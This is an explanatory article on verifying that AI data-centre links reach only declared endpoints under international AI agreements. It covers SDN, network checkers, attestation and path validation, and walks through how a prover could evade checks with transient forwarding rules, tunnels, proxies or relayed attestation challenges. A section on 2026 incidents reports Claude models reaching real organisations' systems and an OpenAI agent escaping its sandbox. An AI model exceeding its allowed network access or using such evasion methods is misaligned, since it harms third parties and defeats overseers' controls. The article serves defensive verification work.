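# Verifying that AI data-centre links reach only declared endpoints

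## What it means for a link to reach only declared endpoints

Verifying data-centre links means confirming, from outside, that an AI data centre's network connections lead only where its operator claims they do. It belongs partly to computer security and partly to arms control. Most work on it dates from 2024 or later and is part of a wider effort to find out how states could check each other's compliance with rules on AI. Nearly all the methods are proposals or small prototypes.

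In a simple case, an operator runs a *cluster*, a set of AI chips networked to work on one job. The chips are grouped into *pods*, which have very fast internal links. The operator declares that two optical fibres leave the building, one to a sister site 40 kilometres away for nightly backups and the other to a gateway where customers send questions to a language model and collect the answers. A foreign government that has signed an agreement limiting the training of large models wants proof that this declaration is complete and true.

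Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, borrow two terms from computer security for these roles. The *prover* runs the data centre and makes the claim, and the *verifier* checks the claim without trusting the prover. Network engineers call traffic between a data centre and the outside *north-south traffic*, and traffic between machines inside it *east-west traffic*. Both fibres in the example carry north-south traffic, even though the prover owns the sister site. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, likewise include the operator's own network sites elsewhere in the "outside world".

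### The definition and its four conditions

Baker and colleagues use "declared" to mean self-reported, and apply it to the clusters an organisation owns and the work it runs on them. For links, a *declared endpoint* is a machine, a site or a class of users that the prover has listed as an allowed end of a connection. The prover has to supply the list before the traffic flows, because a list written afterwards can fit any traffic. "End" has to mean the place where someone stores, uses or reads the data, not the next device along the route. Each entry should also state a purpose or an amount, since "the sister site, for nightly backups" is a much narrower claim than "the sister site".

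The full claim then rests on four conditions:

1. The verifier knows every exit from the cluster.
2. Each exit ends at its declared endpoint.
3. That endpoint does not pass data on to undeclared parties.
4. Some limit applies to what crosses, or the prover can account for it.

Together, these conditions imply that the cluster exchanges data only with declared parties and only to the declared extent. Condition 1 means that any data leaving the cluster left through an exit the verifier knows about, condition 2 that it arrived at an endpoint on the list, and condition 3 that it went no further than parties on the list. Condition 4 adds that the traffic matched what the prover declared in kind or quantity. The same reasoning applies in reverse to data coming in.

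Each of the four conditions can fail while the other three hold. If a technician has plugged a cellular modem into a maintenance port, both fibres are still exactly as described and only condition 1 is false. If the fibre to the sister site has been spliced in a roadside cabinet and actually ends at a third building, the backups go to an undeclared recipient, even though the verifier has counted the exits correctly, the sister site forwards nothing and the volume is within bounds. Condition 3 fails if the backups do reach the sister site but its staff copy them to the third building the next morning.

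In the last failure, all the data stays with declared parties. The link to the sister site is declared for nightly backups, but it runs at full speed day and night, carrying gradients, the corrections to a model's parameters that chips have to share while they train it. The two sites are training one large model together, which the agreement was meant to limit, and the verifier has missed it.

Condition 4 is also useful because a verifier can rarely be sure what happens at the far end of a link. If the link carries very little data, or its traffic is recorded, a dishonest endpoint could pass on less. The record need not expose the prover's secrets, because it can store a *hash commitment*, a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data that fixes what the data was without revealing it. If the prover later hands over the original data, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check whether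 it matches.

### Where the definition comes under strain

A public chatbot may have millions of users, and no prover can list their machines in advance. The declaration therefore has to name a class, such as customers with an account, and the verifier checks the gateway that admits them. Condition 2 can still be met this way, but Condition 3 hardly can, because a customer can do anything with an answer, including pass it to an undeclared developer, and some customers may secretly work for the prover. Know-your-customer rules, which require a provider to identify its customers, would narrow the class. But Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that a customer whom one provider refuses can split the work among several others.

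Public services therefore depend mostly on condition 4. Cankaya and colleagues designed their recording device for this kind of traffic, but a sender can still hide a message inside an ordinary-looking question because prompts are free-form text. For a public service, then, "reaches only declared endpoints" can mean little more than "leaves only through the declared gateway, in amounts or forms the verifier can check".

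A proxy receives traffic and forwards it to another machine. By network address it is the end of the connection, and encryption may end there and start again on the other side, so a test of whether data arrived at the machine passes. That result is useless if the machine exists only to send data elsewhere. Under the definition above, a proxy is part of the route, and the prover has to declare whatever is behind it. In practice, a verifier may be unable to distinguish a proxy from a server that does real work, particularly when one machine does both.

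The sister site raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, since it has its own staff, suppliers and fibres. Meeting condition 3 for the first site requires meeting conditions 1 and 2 for the second. To show that the sister site passes nothing on to undeclared parties, the verifier has to find all its exits and trace where they go. If an exit leads to a third site, the verifier has to do the same there, and so on until every path reaches an endpoint that has no further links, or one where a limit or a record makes the remaining uncertainty tolerable. An operator with a dozen linked sites therefore has to prove one claim about the whole group, and a single uninspected building can leave that claim unproven. Relaying between sites is hardest to rule out where the links are fast, as they are between large training clusters.

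### A prover who cheats only when it looks safe

How much proof is enough depends on how the prover is likely to behave. Cryptographers traditionally design either for parties that follow the rules while trying to learn more than they should, or for parties that may break the rules in any way. Rival states can't be relied on to follow the rules, but designing for the second kind of party makes protocols less efficient. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, describe an intermediate type, the *covert adversary*, which is willing to cheat only if it is unlikely to be caught. They had in mind business, politics and diplomacy, where being caught damages a party's reputation. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, applies the model to agreements between rival nations on restrained AI development.

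The central quantity is the deterrence factor ε, which is above 0 and at most 1. A protocol has deterrence ε if the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. In Aumann and Lindell's basic protocol, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a computation and the other picks one at random to open and inspect. A party that has tampered with one copy has a one-in-two chance of being caught, so ε is 1/2. With ten copies, ε rises to 9/10. The definition measures detection per attempt because a party that cheats in only one run out of a hundred can't be caught cheating more often than that.

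In the simplest model, cheating is worthwhile when (1 − ε)G > εL, where ε is the probability of exposure, G the gain from getting away with it and L the loss if exposed. The gain must exceed the loss when ε = 1/2, and nine times the loss when ε = 9/10. The verifier's equipment can raise ε, but L depends on how the other parties would respond to a violation, which Baker and colleagues treat as a separate problem of enforcement.

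Aumann and Lindell stress that the guarantee does not rule out successful cheating. If a check had a one-in-ten chance of catching an illicit transfer on any given day, independently of other days, a training run that needed the link for 30 days would escape detection only about 4 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of 30). A thief who needed a single night to copy a model would escape 90 per cent of the time, and nobody could take the copy back. Deterrence by detection is therefore better suited to enforcing limits on training than to protecting a model from theft.

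Baker and colleagues observe that a prover trying to avoid detection will break the rule whose violation is hardest to notice, so the whole regime is about as strong as its weakest part. The same holds for the four conditions. If the verifier would catch a false endpoint nine times in ten but a hidden exit only two times in ten, the prover would choose the hidden exit, and the overall chance of detection would be about two in ten. This approximation ignores small violations spread over several conditions, which could add up.

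### Who would want the check

States that agree to limit large training runs have the most obvious use for this kind of verification. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, and that a state breaking an agreement would probably spread its chips this way to avoid detection. Counting the chips in each building would reveal little, because the violation depends on the connections between sites. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list a limit on networking, alongside one on computing capacity, among the terms a treaty might impose on data centres.

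Chip exporters and their customers have a commercial reason to verify where links lead. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the United States extended its export restrictions to several further countries for fear that Chinese entities would gain access to chips there or that someone would re-export them. Many buyers in those countries would like to prove that they comply with their licences. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a proposal for chips to confirm their own location, so that owners can show cheaply that they still have them. But a chip can stay in its licensed building and work for a forbidden customer over a cable, so owners would also need separate proof of where the cable leads.

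Developers want to keep their models from being stolen. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are the whole product and fit on a few disks. Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring every copy of a deployed model by preventing its weights from leaving a data centre and then watching that data centre closely. A developer that rents chips from a cloud company could want the same assurance from that company, even without a treaty.

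No rule in Ansari's April 2026 survey required a check that data-centre links reach only declared endpoints. The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on computing figures that developers reported themselves. None had an independent technical way to confirm those figures or to detect that a developer had spread training across reporting boundaries. Export controls depended on verifying a chip's end use after its sale, but provided no way to do so.

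The closest thing to a rule about connections was in US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which set reporting requirements for cloud providers hosting clusters above 10^20 operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of networking. The order used network speed to identify which clusters were large enough to report. A later order revoked it in January 2025. According to Ansari, international proposals had not got past the conceptual or early negotiating stage.

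### How the idea developed

The earliest research focused on link capacity. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues discussed limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart, who credit them, worked through the details later that year. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast internal links and a very slow outside link, which can carry a chatbot's text but not gradients. This approach is relevant to condition 4, and it requires inspectors to have physical access so they can check that the slow link is the group's only outside connection.

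Baker and colleagues supplied a map of the wider problem in 2025. They split verification into four subgoals, which later papers cite by number:

- 1.A: the prover really did the computing work it declared.
- 1.B: that work, accurately described, complies with the rules.
- 2.A: declared clusters are not doing large-scale undeclared work as well.
- 2.B: there are no large undeclared clusters.

One of their six "layers" of verification consists of devices that intercept network traffic, but they mainly mean east-west traffic, the data that chips exchange with each other. In the same year, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, described networking hardware and enclosures that would make cryptographic commitments about all traffic. Cankaya and colleagues credit them with the term "digital perimeters" for this arrangement, which would hold the prover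 to a fixed record of everything that crosses a boundary around the computing equipment. Harack and colleagues consider the underlying technology mature but caution that the difficulty, cost and time of installing it at scale are unknown. Their scheme also needs inspection and continuous monitoring to ensure that no network hardware is present except the verified hardware, which is the same requirement as condition 1.

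Cankaya and colleagues place their own version, a set of taps at the north-south boundary, under subgoals 1.A and 2.A. A verifier can test the prover's account against the record of what went in and out, and the prover has no unrecorded way to send out the results of work it cannot account for. They note that the taps do not directly stop a secret computation inside the cluster, but are meant to stop its results from getting out. They assume that physical monitoring rules out hidden transmitters and extra cables, and do not try to solve that problem themselves.

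Finding undeclared data centres (Subgoal 2.B) is a separate problem, which methods for verifying links assume is solved. A hidden site with its own chips, power and staff needs no connection to any declared cluster, so perfect knowledge of the declared links would not expose it. Wasil and colleagues list other tools for finding such sites, including satellite and infrared imaging, energy monitoring, customs records and whistleblowers. They also list ways to evade these tools, such as building underground or releasing waste heat into a large body of water. Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips through their narrow supply chain to work better than searching for secret buildings. The two problems overlap if a known data centre houses an undeclared cluster beside a declared one, which Baker and colleagues allow is possible. A cable between the two clusters would never leave the building,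 so a verifier who watches only the building's outer connections would miss it.

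## Why software-defined network settings do not prove where data goes

In many large data centres, central software determines which machines can exchange data over the existing fibres, an arrangement called *software-defined networking* (SDN). An operator may therefore be able to connect two clusters in the same building without adding a cable. A verifier could ask for a copy of the settings and compare it with the prover's declaration. This is useful evidence if the prover is honest but weak evidence if the prover wants to mislead, because the prover can change the settings in seconds and owns the equipment that reports them.

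### How software steers traffic

Data crosses a network in packets, each with a header that contains the sender's address, the destination address and other fields. A switch receives packets through one port and sends them out through another according to its forwarding table. *Forwarding Tables Verification through Representative Header Sets* (2016) defines this table as an ordered list of rules, each with a condition on the header and an action. The switch applies the first rule that matches.

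In a traditional network, switches and routers set many of their own forwarding rules by exchanging messages with their neighbours. In software-defined networking (SDN), a program called the *controller* computes the rules for all the switches and sends them out over a standard interface. An operator can redirect traffic by changing the controller's instructions, without visiting any switch.

Google's paper *Jupiter Evolving* (Poutievski, Mashayekhi and colleagues, 2022) describes Jupiter, the network inside its data centres. Jupiter connects blocks of machines whose switches take their rules from a controller called Orion. Every 30 seconds, Google's software adds up how many bytes each block has sent to every other block. It uses these figures to predict demand and divide traffic among the available paths, and it responds to changes within seconds to minutes. About 60 per cent of the traffic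 goes straight from the source block to the destination block, and the rest passes through one other block. The route between two machines can therefore change from one minute to the next.

Operators also lay *virtual networks* over the physical one, which let several customers or departments share switches while each appears to have a private network. *Applying Formal Methods to Networking* (2013), a survey, lists several ways of keeping them apart, including virtual local networks, firewalls and software that divides a network's rules among its users. Jupiter uses a similar technique to stop packets looping. Its switches have two virtual forwarding tables, one for traffic that starts in the block and one for traffic passing through, so two packets with the same destination can leave through different ports depending on where they came in.

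A *tunnel* wraps one packet inside another. The switches along the route act only on the outer header, and the device at the far end unwraps the packet and forwards the inner one to the address in its own header. If the sender has encrypted the inner packet, nobody without the key can read that address. A tunnel from a cluster to its sister site could carry packets addressed to a third building, and the rules on every switch between the two sites would look the same as they do for ordinary backups.

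If a network uses only packet switches, an inspector who traces the fibres can at least list which devices are neighbours. *Optical circuit switches* make that harder because they change the path of the light. Each fibre from a block plugs into the front panel of the switch, and tiny mirrors inside, moved by software, direct its light into another fibre. Google Cloud (2022) reported that Google had spent eight years integrating the technology into Jupiter, where one installation can have up to 256 of these switches. When Google adds blocks to a working network, it can rearrange the existing connections without moving any fibre that is already plugged in.

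Most of Jupiter's own control software works only with the connections that the optical switches create and has no information about the switches themselves. An inspector who exported the rules from the packet switches would lack that information too, and one who followed a fibre by hand would reach a front panel without knowing where the light goes next. In 2022 a rearrangement took about an hour because Google used its procedure for physical rewiring, but Poutievski and colleagues write that it could be as fast as a routing change. They saw little benefit in rearranging blocks more often than every few weeks, though they expected large machine-learning jobs to change that.

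### One set of cables, two reachability maps

Suppose an operator has a declared cluster, a fibre to a sister site and a line to a customer gateway, all connected to one switch. The same switch has a cable to a second cluster in the building, which the operator has not declared. For simplicity, addresses are four bits long. The sister site has the addresses beginning with 10, and the gateway has those beginning with 01. The switch has three rules for packets from the declared cluster, in this order:

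1. Send 10xx to the sister site, where each x can be 0 or 1.
2. Send 01xx to the gateway.
3. Drop everything else.

An inspector copies the rules at 02:00:00 and correctly concludes that the declared cluster cannot reach the second one. Five seconds later, the controller puts a new rule at the top of the list. This rule sends packets addressed to 1011 to the second cluster.

| Destination address | Where the packet goes at 02:00:00 | Where the packet goes at 02:00:05 |
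|---|---|---|
| 1000, 1001, 1010 | Sister site | Sister site |
| 1011 | Sister site | Undeclared cluster |
| 01xx | Customer gateway | Customer gateway |
| Any other | Nowhere | Nowhere |

A similar rule in the other direction would let the second cluster reply. At 02:00:45 the controller deletes the new rules. The settings match the inspector's copy again, and nobody has touched a cable. A link of 400 gigabits per second can carry 2 terabytes in those 40 seconds, enough for a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each.

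An inspection of settings is therefore valid only for the moment it takes place. Repeating it at random times helps against some violations. If an illicit rule is in place for a fraction f of the time, n independent inspections find it with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. Ten inspections would have a 99.9 per cent chance of exposing a joint training run that used the link half the time, but a hundred inspections spread over a day would have only about a 4.5 per cent chance of exposing a single 40-second transfer. Both figures assume the prover gets no warning. In practice, a request to read a switch is likely to pass through the prover's systems, and the controller could delete the rule before the request is answered.

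If one of Jupiter's optical switches loses contact with the controller, it keeps its last set of light paths. After an inspection, a verifier could in principle freeze those paths by disconnecting the control line and sealing it. The packet switches would stay programmable, though, and the operator would lose the flexibility it bought the optical switches for. If the power is cut, the optical switches lose their settings, so nobody can tell from the switches afterwards which fibres they had joined.

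### What network checkers prove

Engineers have written programs that analyse network settings exhaustively, so that they do not have to rely on a few test packets. Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown (2012), in *Header Space Analysis*, treat a header of L bits as a point in a space of 2^L possible headers. They represent each switch by a transfer function T, which takes a header h arriving at port p and returns a set of results:

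T(h, p) → {(h₁, p₁), (h₂, p₂), …}

The set is empty if the switch drops the packet, and it has several members if the switch sends out copies. The header may change, for example when a device replaces an address or wraps the packet in a tunnel. A second function, Γ, represents the cables. It takes a packet at one end of a cable and returns the same packet at the other end.

To find out whether machine a can send anything to machine b, the program starts with every possible header at a and applies these functions in turn along every path to b:

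R(a→b) = ⋃ Tₙ(Γ(Tₙ₋₁(… Γ(T₁(h, p)) …)))

The union covers all the paths. If the result is empty, no packet from a can reach b under the given rules. Otherwise, the program works backwards to find which headers a would have to send. In the four-bit example, the result for the undeclared cluster is empty at 02:00:00 and contains the single address 1011 five seconds later.

Real packet headers have far too many possible values to test one by one, but networks treat many of them the same way. *Applying Formal Methods to Networking* reports that 71 access lists and 1,584 rules in Stanford University's network reduced to 21 distinct conditions. Kazemian and colleagues verified reachability between two parts of Stanford's backbone in 13 seconds and found all its forwarding loops in under ten minutes.

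A check that takes seconds is too slow to stop a bad rule before it takes effect. *VeriFlow* (Khurshid, Zou and colleagues, 2013) describes a faster checker that sits between the controller and the switches and intercepts each new rule. It groups packets into classes that the network treats identically and re-examines only the classes that the new rule affects. In a simulated network of 172 routers, using a recorded trace of 90,000 routing updates, checking an update took 0.38 milliseconds on average and less than a millisecond in 97.8 per cent of cases. The checker can block a rule that breaks a policy, or install it and alert the operator. *Real Time Network Policy Checking using Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Chang and colleagues, 2013) presents a comparable tool and explains that earlier checkers could not keep up because they had to collect information from the entire network.

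One of VeriFlow's policies requires every path to pass through one of several monitoring points, which is close to what a verifier of data-centre links would want. Khurshid and colleagues tested it on a copy of the settings from Stanford's backbone network, which had 16 routers, including two gateways to the outside world. Checking that all traffic passed through one of the gateways took about 68 milliseconds per location. In the four-bit example, VeriFlow could have blocked the new rule at 02:00:05, but only if the rule had reached VeriFlow.

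### When the prover owns the controller, the switches and the logs

Both checkers calculate what follows from a list of rules and a map of the cables. The result describes the real network only if the list and map are complete and the switches follow the listed rules.

Khurshid and colleagues designed VeriFlow to help network operators catch faulty rules without having to trust complicated controller software that someone else may have written. Such an operator owns the switches and has no reason to deceive the checker, but under an international agreement on AI, the operator is the party under suspicion.

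Such a prover can break the first premise by leaving something out. If the map omits a cable, a checker will prove that no data can cross that cable. If a switch accepts commands over a second connection, VeriFlow never receives those commands. Even an honest operator would find it difficult to provide a complete map. VeriFlow assumes a complete view of the network, which Khurshid and colleagues say would be hard to obtain in real time with more than one controller. Jupiter divides control so that one failure cannot affect the whole network. Each block has its own control domain, the links between blocks have four more, and the optical switches have another four.

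The early tools also could not handle some kinds of rule. The VeriFlow prototype could not handle rules that change packet headers. Header space analysis could, but according to *Initial Service Provider DevOps concept, capabilities and proposed tools* (2015) it could not handle stateful rules, whose effect depends on earlier traffic. For example, a firewall rule may let a reply in only after a request has gone out. Better software can fix these gaps, but it can't account for a cable or a controller that the prover has concealed.

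The verifier could read the tables directly from the switches instead of relying on the prover's list. This still depends on the second premise, because the prover can replace the switch software that reports the tables. A modified switch could report one table and forward packets using another. Signed reports from the switches about the software they run would make this harder. The prover's logs could also be false. A hash commitment would stop the prover from altering a log later, but not from writing a false one in the first place. A software traffic monitor, such as one that researchers tested in 2026, would have the same weakness if it ran on machines the prover controlled.

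*WedgeTail* (2017) deals with switches that may not follow their rules. It uses header space analysis to predict the path a packet should take, and it can obtain the actual path from NetSight, a troubleshooting system that retrieves the ports and header values at each hop. A difference between the two paths indicates a problem. This is a sensible defence for an operator who suspects an intruder has taken over a few switches. But if the prover owns all the switches, it also owns the equipment that records the actual path.

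Test packets give the verifier some independent evidence. If an inspector at the cluster sends a random number and a colleague at the sister site receives it, there is a working path between them. But the test can't rule out other paths. Switches can copy packets, which is why header space analysis treats a switch's output as a set, so the number could also have reached the undeclared cluster.

### Addresses and domain names as labels

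Many organisations restrict outward traffic with an *allow-list*, a list of permitted destinations, usually network addresses or domain names. An enforced allow-list does not prove condition 2, that each exit ends at its declared endpoint, though a verifier might mistake it for proof.

An address is a label in the packet header, and the switches along the route determine which machine receives the packet. In the four-bit example, 1011 was a permitted address of the sister site throughout the night, but for 40 seconds packets with that label went to a different cluster. A log of destination addresses would contain nothing unusual. Devices along the route can also replace addresses, as many home routers do when several computers share one internet connection.

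Before data can be sent to a domain name, a directory service has to translate the name into an address. Whoever controls the name can change the translation at any time, and large services use a single name for machines in many places. An allow-list of names can therefore show, at most, who was supposed to receive the data. It doesn't show where the receiving machine is, and it doesn't help verify condition 3, because a permitted machine may be a proxy.

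### Two isolation failures in 2026

Two AI developers disclosed in 2026 that systems they had believed were cut off from the internet could reach it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes tests in which the company's Claude models tried to break into fictional computer systems. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given an outside partner's test machines access without either company knowing. The models then gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In one case, a fictional company shared its name with a real website.

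The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic identified all three on 24 July, after a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to start reviewing 141,006 test runs. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic had yet to reach the third. Anthropic writes that carefully checking all internet access paths before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

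On 20 September, an AI agent that OpenAI was training reached the public internet through a gap in the network filtering. The training environment should have given it only a stored copy of web pages. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*, the agent sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot. A staff member acknowledged an alert within three minutes, but the training run did not stop automatically as intended, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped it by hand. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI had already improved its test security after its agents attacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July.

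In an incident report quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions, pauses training* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its safety case had assumed the model could not access the live internet. OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed a fix and run further security tests.

Neither case involved a link between clusters, and a test environment is much smaller than the boundary of a data centre. The cases are still relevant because the isolation failed without any deception. Both companies had strong reasons to want it to work, and each had full access to its own settings or to the partner who managed them. A verifier who relied on their declarations would also have wrongly concluded that the environments were isolated.

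### What software controls can do, and what hardware would have to add

Errors like Anthropic's are also a good reason to use software controls. A reachability checker determines whether a supposedly isolated machine has any path to the outside, and with accurate settings it might have found the open path before the tests began. Such a check need not slow a network much. In an emulated network, VeriFlow reduced the number of connections completed per second by at most 0.74 per cent and added about 7 milliseconds to the time needed to set one up. VeriFlow ran on a single desktop computer. Firewalls and allow-lists also restrict an outsider who has broken into one server but can't change the network's rules.

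Settings can be of some use to a verifier even if the prover is dishonest. A prover who submits false settings has to keep them consistent with everything else inspectors might see, which probably requires help from network engineers, any of whom could report the deception. A detailed declaration also contains specific claims that inspectors can check against independent measurements. Software can be in place long before anyone has designed, tested and installed special equipment.

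Proving where data goes would require independent hardware that continuously observes the traffic itself and that the prover can't reprogram. The hardware would have to cover every path the data could take, and physical inspection would have to confirm this because software can't. One place to put it is the data centre's outside connection, where Cankaya and colleagues would put their recording taps.

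Another possibility is an *inline network card*, which all data between a server and the rest of the cluster must pass through. An agreement could require cards whose software and keys the verifier controls. Baker and colleagues include network cards among the places where a verifier could tap the traffic between servers. An inline card could also enforce the declaration by rejecting packets for undeclared destinations and encrypting the rest so that only a matching card at the declared endpoint could read them. If the prover's switches then diverted a packet to an undeclared cluster, that cluster could not read it, so the verifier would no longer have to trust the forwarding rules between the two cards.

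This would be a large undertaking. A cluster of 100,000 chips, with eight to a server, would need at least one card for each of its 12,500 servers. The prover would worry about a rival's device handling all its data and might reasonably insist on inspecting the design. Inspectors would still have to check that no server had a second, unofficial card. Chips in the same pod can exchange data over direct links that bypass the network card, and Baker and colleagues think tapping those links would be very difficult. Each card would also need a way to confirm that the card at the other end was genuine and still running the verifier's software.

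## What attestation of devices and routes can show

*Remote attestation* is the usual way to confirm what software a distant machine is running. The machine measures its own software and signs the result with a key that its owner can't read, and another party checks the signature. Inspectors could use it to check the network cards, switches and AI chips along a declared link without visiting each one. Attestation mainly helps with condition 2, that each exit ends at its declared endpoint. It helps less with condition 1, because a device's signature covers only that device, not the cables around it.

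### One exchange from start to finish

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards, describes a general architecture for attestation in RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023). RFC 9334 calls the device that reports on itself the *attester* and its report *evidence*. A verifier assesses the evidence, and *relying parties* act on the verdict, for example by letting the device join a network. Under an international agreement, the outside verifier or someone it trusts would have to make the assessment. If the prover made it, the verdict would be one more unverified claim.

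Suppose inspectors want to check the switch that sends nightly backups to the sister site. The exchange has four steps:

1. **Challenge.** The verifier sends the switch a new random number.
2. **Measurement.** When the switch started up, permanent code computed a hash of the bootloader before running it, and the bootloader then did the same for the operating system. A security chip, such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), has stored the results.
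3. **Signature.** The security chip signs the random number together with the stored results, using a key that never leaves the chip.
4. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the signature and the random number, then compares the measurements with *reference values*, the hashes of approved software.

The random number stops the prover from replaying an answer it recorded before changing the software. The security chip protects the measurements by combining each one with everything it has stored so far:

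r_new = H(r_old ‖ m)

Here r is the stored value, m is the latest measurement, H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two strings of data. Malicious software that loads later can add measurements, but it can't remove the earlier ones or restore the value that approved software would have produced.

Birkholz and colleagues note that a TPM doesn't collect measurements, so another component has to supply them. The chain of measurements therefore depends on the first piece of code, which nothing has measured, and the verifier normally relies on the manufacturer to vouch for it. The manufacturer also establishes the device's identity. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* describes a service that compares a device's signature with a registry of public keys collected during manufacturing. An inspector could build a similar registry by recording each device's key at installation.

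*Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (RFC 9683; Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) turns the general architecture into a workflow for checking the firmware and software of network equipment. *A YANG Data Model for Challenge-Response-Based Remote Attestation (CHARRA) Procedures* (Bhandari, Voit and colleagues, 2024), a companion published the same month, defines the commands for retrieving the evidence.

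A switch may run for months between restarts, and an attacker who takes over its operating system in that time may not alter its start-up measurements. *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, a list of proposals before the IETF, includes a 2025 draft that would let a verifier subscribe to a stream of attestation events. This would shorten the gap between checks, but it could reveal only changes that the device measures.

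A match with the reference values shows that the switch loaded approved software, but not that the software is harmless. Large operators often write their own switch software, so the verifier would have to review each new version and confirm that the installed program was built from the reviewed code. Start-up measurements don't cover the forwarding rules, which can change at any time. But approved software could report its current rules truthfully, and a switch whose software had been modified to misreport them would fail the start-up check.

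### What the signatures cover

An AI chip, a network card and a switch can each produce this kind of evidence if they have suitable security hardware. The connection between them usually relies on encryption. *MACsec* encrypts Ethernet traffic between neighbouring devices, while *IPsec* can protect traffic between two machines separated by many networks. Both attach an authentication code that only someone with the session's secret key can compute from the data.

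| Part of the link | What a valid result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip | A known chip started with approved firmware | Who is using the chip, and which other devices are in the server |
| Network card | A known card is running software that may restrict destinations | Whether the server has a second card or a modem |
| Switch | Approved software is applying and reporting the forwarding rules | Whether a splitter copies the light after it leaves the switch |
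| MACsec session | The neighbouring device holds the session key | Where that device is, and what happens after decryption |
| IPsec session | A machine at the far end holds the session key | Whether that machine is a proxy, and whether anyone else has the key |

The attestation and the IPsec session have to refer to the same device. Suppose the sister site has a genuine server that passes attestation, but a different machine beside it holds the key to the session. The verifier would receive a valid attestation and a valid session without learning that the data went to the second machine. To prevent this, the attested software can generate the key pair that sets up the session and include the public key in the signed evidence. The verifier then knows that the session ends inside the attested server, provided the software never exports the private key.

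A prover could also relay the challenge. A switch with modified software would receive the random number and forward it to an unmodified switch of the same model in a storeroom, and the unmodified switch would return a valid answer. A registry of keys would expose the relay if the storeroom switch were unregistered. But the prover could move the registered switch into the storeroom and install the modified one in its place, so the verifier would also need seals, inspections or a session key tied to the registered device.

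A second cable is harder to rule out. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues point out that network cards and switches receive information only about devices directly connected to them. They also found that a server's main processor may have information about its own network connections but not about the layout of the cluster. Cluster management software has more complete information, but they doubt that it could enforce restrictions securely, because a prover might easily tamper with it or work around it.

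The verifier could combine the local reports into a map. If every port on every approved switch is either disabled or connected to an approved device, the prover can't attach an undeclared cluster to one of those ports without changing the map. A hidden link would have to start somewhere else, such as a server's maintenance port or a splitter in the middle of a fibre. This conclusion depends on the software detecting every port the hardware has, which only physical inspection can establish.

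O'Gara and colleagues also discuss giving each AI chip a cryptographic identity, so that it exchanges data only with authorised chips. A regulator could adjust how many other chips each one may connect to. One way to enforce this would be to encrypt all traffic leaving the chips and control who receives the decryption keys. Nvidia's H100 already has circuits that encrypt data sent to the server's main processor, but the faster direct links between chips would probably need their own.

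Attestation's weak point is that one cheating device can relay data for many others. A prover who compromised a small number of chips could use them to carry averaged gradients between two clusters that otherwise appeared separate. Because so few chips are needed, even a very expensive attack on a single chip could be worthwhile. The verifier therefore gains little from knowing that 99 per cent of devices passed attestation if the remaining 1 per cent could connect the clusters.

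### Evidence that a packet followed a route

Methods for *path validation* add evidence to packets as they travel. *Proof of transit*, developed in IETF drafts, divides a secret among the nodes that a packet is supposed to pass through. For example, if the secret is 10, the verifier hides it in the line p(x) = 10 + 3x and gives the first node p(1) = 13 and the second p(2) = 16. Each packet carries a random number, here 20, which both nodes use in a second line, q(x) = 20 + 5x.

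The first node adds 2 × (13 + 25) = 76 to a running total in the packet, and the second subtracts 16 + 30 = 46. The total is 30, the sum of the secret and the random number, so the check succeeds. If the packet had skipped the second node, the total would have been 76 and the check would have failed. The multipliers 2 and −1 work because they recover a line's value at x = 0 from its values at x = 1 and x = 2. Real versions do the same arithmetic modulo a large prime and usually involve more nodes.

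OPT, a research design from 2014, uses a chain of authentication codes instead. Each router i shares a key Kᵢ with the destination and replaces the value in the packet according to

Vᵢ = MAC(Kᵢ, Vᵢ₋₁)

where MAC is a function that computes an authentication code. The destination repeats the calculation for the agreed route and compares the result with the value in the packet. A missing router or a different order gives the wrong answer. ICING, a design from 2011, also has each router check that the packet has passed the earlier nodes and that the operators along the route consented to carry it.

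SCION, an alternative internet architecture already in commercial use, lets a sender choose among routes that network operators have authorised. Each packet contains an authentication code for each operator's part of the route, and routers reject packets with invalid codes. However, the basic design doesn't give the receiver proof of every hop.

Engineers have also proposed attested routing to the IETF. *Trusted Path Routing* would send sensitive traffic only over links between devices that had recently passed attestation. *Network Attestation for Secure Routing*, proposed in 2024, would add evidence that the traffic had followed such a path. Combining the two kinds of evidence makes sense when the verifier distrusts the prover, because path validation alone shows only that someone used the right keys. A prover that could read all the routers' keys could produce every code on one computer,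 whatever route the packet took.

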